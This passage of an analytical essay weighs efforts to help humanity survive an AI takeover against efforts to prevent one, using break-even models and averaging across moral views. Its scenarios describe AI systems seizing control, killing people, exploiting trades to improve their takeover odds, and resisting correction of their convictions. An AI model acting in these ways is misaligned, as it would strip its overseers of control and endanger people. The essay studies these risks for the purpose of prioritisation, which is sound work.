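| The survival effort adds 1 point instead of 5 | 36% |
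| The prevention effort cuts takeover by 1 point instead of 0.1 | 57% |
| Both efforts shift their chance by 1 point | 105% |

In the last case, a confined future would have to be better than a future without takeover. The result depends mostly on *m*, which nobody has measured. Far fewer people work on surviving a takeover than on preventing one, so there may be easy gains left. But it may also be impossible to improve the odds of survival, in which case even someone who gives a confined future the highest possible value should put all their effort into prevention.

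### Whether the odds of survival should change anyone's plans

Greenblatt doesn't think his own estimates are "very action-guiding". He says that on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because humanity would lose control even if it survived, and the future would probably be much less good.

The model supports him on the choice between the two efforts. The bar is 9.2% if a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and 9.9% if it has a 90% chance. Hardly anyone's value for *c* is between those two figures. This assumes the survival effort can add 5 points in either case, although in practice the starting odds might affect how easy they are to improve.

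But people also have to decide how much preventing takeover matters compared with their other goals. Cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point gains 1 − *s* × *c* points of value, where *s* is the chance that humanity survives a takeover and *c* is the value of a confined future as a fraction of the value of a full one. On the total view, the gain is practically 1 whatever the odds of survival. For someone who sets *c* at 0.8, the gain is 0.92 if extinction is 90% likely after a takeover and 0.28 if it is 10% likely. In the second case the same work is less than a third as valuable, and such a person might reasonably switch to preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

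The odds that a takeover causes extinction can also decide whether building superintelligence is a good idea. Suppose never building it would be worth 0.9, and the chance of takeover is still 20%. With *c* at 0.8, building it is worth 0.82 if most takeovers cause extinction and 0.94 if few do, so building it is the better choice only in the second case. On the total view, building it is worth 0.8 in both cases, so never building it is better either way.

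Greenblatt makes the same claim about deaths, suggesting that it matters little for people's plans whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation. With a 20% chance of takeover and 8 billion people alive, the difference is about a billion expected deaths, which matters a lot on a person-affecting view. His claim therefore holds fairly well for people who mainly care about the galaxies, and for anyone choosing between the two efforts. On satiable and person-affecting views, it fails for larger decisions about how much risk to accept.

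### Averaging over moral views

A comfortable confined future is far better than extinction on many moral views and worse on hardly any, but that isn't enough to show it is worth aiming for, even for someone unsure which view is right, as most people are. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* discusses a similar argument for vegetarianism, that eating meat may be wrong while avoiding it certainly isn't. The article replies that such arguments almost never work, because someone who sees nothing wrong with meat still has a self-interested reason to eat it. Similarly, working on the fallback takes time away from preventing takeover, which is a loss on the total view.

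So the views need weighing. MacAskill and Moorhouse work through an example with three utilitarian views and a one-third credence in each.

| Outcome | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, across the three views. Replacing the stand-in 0.0001 with 10⁻²² would leave the average at about 0.53, so the result depends almost entirely on the credence in the other two views. In the break-even model, anyone whose combined credence in those two is more than about 12% would favor the survival effort, because 12% of 0.8 is just above the break-even value.

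That conclusion seems too easy. It follows from giving the best feasible future the value 1 on every view, which assumes that all three views see the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this choice arbitrary. Each view determines how large some differences in value are compared with others on that same view, but not how large they are compared with differences on the other views.

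### A safe option and a grand one

To test how much the exchange rate matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options. (They use "eutopia" for a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. The calculations below give it the full value of 1.)

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0 | 20% | 10% |

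With the values in the previous table, and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the options score as follows. The last column replaces the 10% chance of dystopia with an extra 10% chance of extinction, so the upside option has a 70% chance of eutopia and a 30% chance of extinction.

| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Upside-focused without dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
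| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 | 0.7 |

As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it, the upside option scores far worse than extinction, entirely because its 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 points. The safety option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, but it was ahead only because it avoided dystopia. Without dystopia, the upside option leads by 0.7 to 0.53, even on the scaling that had favored safety.

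After the change, the safety option still scores higher on both views with a ceiling, by 0.77 to 0.7. The upside option wins overall because the safety option scores only 0.05 on the view without a ceiling. A person would need about 90% credence in the views with a ceiling to prefer the safety option again. With equal credences, the safety option would also regain its lead if just 1 part in 20,000 of the upside option's probability moved from extinction back to dystopia.

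This counts both for and against a fallback. The safety option has no chance of dystopia by stipulation, but humans under an AI's control would have no such guarantee. If 1 part in 6,000 of the safety option's probability moved from common-sense utopia to dystopia, it would be worse than extinction too. The −10,000 and the 0.0001 are both stand-ins, so these fractions matter less than how easily the worst outcomes dominate the average when one view puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be.

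### Other ways to put the views on one scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it implausible to set the scale by the best and worst feasible futures, because these depend on the size of the universe. If a person using this method learned that the universe was a billion times larger than she had thought, she would give the unbounded view a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects hadn't changed.

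Variance normalization avoids this by rescaling each view's scores so that their spread over a fixed range of possible outcomes is the same for every view. No view then has more at stake than another in general. With this method, MacAskill and Moorhouse find the two options about equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead.

They also try matching the views two at a time. Suffering seems to count the same on the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, since twice as much is twice as bad on both. Good futures seem to count the same on the two views with a ceiling. With the illustrative values above, the worst feasible future should then score −10,000 on the unbounded view, as it does on the view with only a ceiling, so all of the unbounded view's scores are multiplied by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and still 1 on the others. The upside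 option now averages about 1,670 and the safety option about 170, even with the chance of dystopia included.

The fallback does badly on this scale. Common-sense utopia averages 0.87 and the best feasible future 3,334, so *c* is about 0.00026, far below the 9% bar. The stand-in numbers do matter here, because if a realistic figure for the unbounded view is closer to 10⁻²² than to 0.0001, that view's stakes would be much larger and *c* even smaller.

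MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively think the unbounded view should count for more than the simple average allows, at least when every option is better than extinction. One objection they mention is that someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might expect unbounded views to favor having most of their influence in worlds where people could create even more value, perhaps an infinite amount, which would leave them little influence in this one. The objection is ingenious, but it requires treating moral views as parties that bargain over imaginary worlds. No method is generally accepted, and the fallback's value under moral uncertainty ranges from over half of the best future's to practically nothing, depending on the method.

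### What a fallback has going for it

The strongest practical argument for this fallback is that whoever controls the cosmos can spare Earth while giving up almost nothing. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), which lists backup plans for misaligned AI, discusses making such an AI more likely to give humans "a small utopia". According to the essay, the necessary surveillance would probably also take few resources and wouldn't interfere much with people's happiness.

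An AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources, as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* warns, but people might need to shift its motives only slightly. *Project Ideas* suggests studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape the "personalities" of language models, to find out which traits are easy to influence. For example, an AI trained only on games where one side's gain is the other's loss might be more likely to become spiteful.

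Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could instill partial concern for humanity and still lose control. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine engineers who make a superintelligence care about everything good except novelty, and argue that such engineers could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished. This is convincing for anything so intricate. But *Project Ideas* aims for simpler traits, such as a lack of spite and some desire for humans to do well by their own standards, and these might be easier to produce than obedience to human correction. Still, the essay cautions that ordinary fine-tuning might not carry over to a situation in which humans have lost control, and it calls one of its ideas, training several models and deploying the one that tests best, a "hail-mary".

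A protected home could also help people think clearly. *Sanctuary for Humans* considers a future in which people keep control of AI and have to decide what to do with the universe. It warns that people may reject any plan that replaces them, even one they ought to accept, because it is hard to reason well under threat. If everyone alive had a guaranteed place on Earth or in the solar system, they could judge plans for the rest more impartially. Baum and Owe argue that a reserve limits the damage from moral mistakes, and it might also prevent some of those mistakes. It wouldn't remove every bias. One reader of the essay still wanted the whole future to be somewhere they would like to live.

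Some work on the fallback could matter even to a total utilitarian, mostly because of its effects beyond Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that an AI with some concern for humanity might take over without violence and leave a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth. Better values might also lead it to build a happy civilization elsewhere instead of something worthless. Suppose that in the break-even model the AI would otherwise waste the cosmos. An effort that raised the value of what it built by 0.5% of the value of a future without takeover would then gain 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, which equals the gain from the prevention effort on the total view.

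### What a fallback could cost

A fallback may make defeat easier to accept. "P(doom)" commonly means a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster, and *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* points out that a low figure can hide a much higher estimate of existential risk. Someone who doesn't consider humanity doomed if it keeps only the solar system can give a P(doom) of 20% while believing that there is a 90–98% chance of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Listeners may conclude from the low figure that things are going well.

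Readers of that post disagreed about which meaning was sensible. One thought it absurd to put the loss of resources nobody has yet in the same category as everyone's violent death, because most people judge the future against what they have now. The reply was that humanity could still get much more than an AI's leftovers by preparing longer before it builds superintelligence. Both points seem right, and together they suggest giving separate numbers for extinction and disempowerment. *Taboo P(doom)* adds a practical reason to separate them, since the two plausibly take different measures to prevent.

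Suppose the survival effort succeeds, but AI developers become less careful because a takeover sounds less terrible. In the model, with *c* at 0.8, the effort does more harm than good if this complacency raises the chance of takeover by more than 2.2 percentage points. With *c* at 0.1, a rise of 0.11 points is enough, and on the total view almost any rise is. The people most worried about complacency are therefore likely to be those who value the fallback least.

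People might also lock in the loss themselves, for instance by signing away the rest of the cosmos in return for a guarantee about Earth. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a structurally similar example, in which a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0% but would make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. This is a bad trade, since 95% of the value for certain is less than a 99% chance of all of it. A treaty that confined humanity forever would give up much more than 5% on most views that assign the galaxies any value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than 10% of the achievable value, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves.

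Agreements that expire would reduce this danger. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends them for space resources and AI rights, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project behind the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. An AI that had already taken over could ignore an expiry date, so these agreements help only while humans still have bargaining power.

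### When the two aims help each other

Some traits, such as valuing each additional resource less than the last, would make an AI both less likely to attempt a takeover and more generous after one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI with an even chance of seizing everything. If it valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it half the universe to make cooperation as attractive as a takeover attempt. If its gains leveled off, a much smaller share would be enough. On the curve used earlier for satiable views, an AI that is halfway to its ceiling with one star would consider a guaranteed star as good as a coin flip for the whole cosmos. After a takeover, the same AI would lose very little by leaving humans a star.

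Promises and bargains might lead to such an arrangement, but they have limits. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that giving AIs what they want isn't a permanent solution, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* worries that an AI could use trades to improve its chances of takeover, for example by asking for scientific simulations in return.

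In other cases, the aims conflict. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people if they take over, since they would have more trouble winning without mass killing. Defenses that make takeover harder but don't rule it out could therefore make it deadlier. Suppose a defense cuts the chance of takeover from 20% to 19%. For someone who sets *c* at 0.8, it does more harm than good if it also lowers the chance of surviving a takeover by more than 2.6 percentage points. On the total view, the defense is still worth having. Greenblatt also notes that some measures could save lives without stopping takeover in the long run, by preventing earlier attempts that would have failed but killed many people.

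A similar conflict arises over whether developers should aim for an AI with good values of its own or one that lets people correct it. *How to Make the Future Better* calls for more work on values, partly because they would still matter after humans lost control, but acknowledges that there may be major trade-offs between the two aims. An AI with firm moral convictions might resist attempts to change them. If those convictions made it slightly more willing to take over, a total utilitarian would want to know how well it would use the galaxies, while someone with a person-affecting view would want to know how it would treat the people it ruled.

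Research into how training shapes an AI's character is probably the best candidate for common ground, because it might reveal how to make AIs both accept correction and be kinder. Suppose such a project cut the chance of takeover by 0.05 points and raised survival by 3 points, for the same budget as the two original efforts. On the total view, it would do half as much good as the prevention effort. With *c* at 0.8, it would do about 62% as much good as the survival effort and over ten times as much as the prevention effort. Neither side would choose it alone, but two funders who disagreed about the value of a confined future could sensibly pay for it together.
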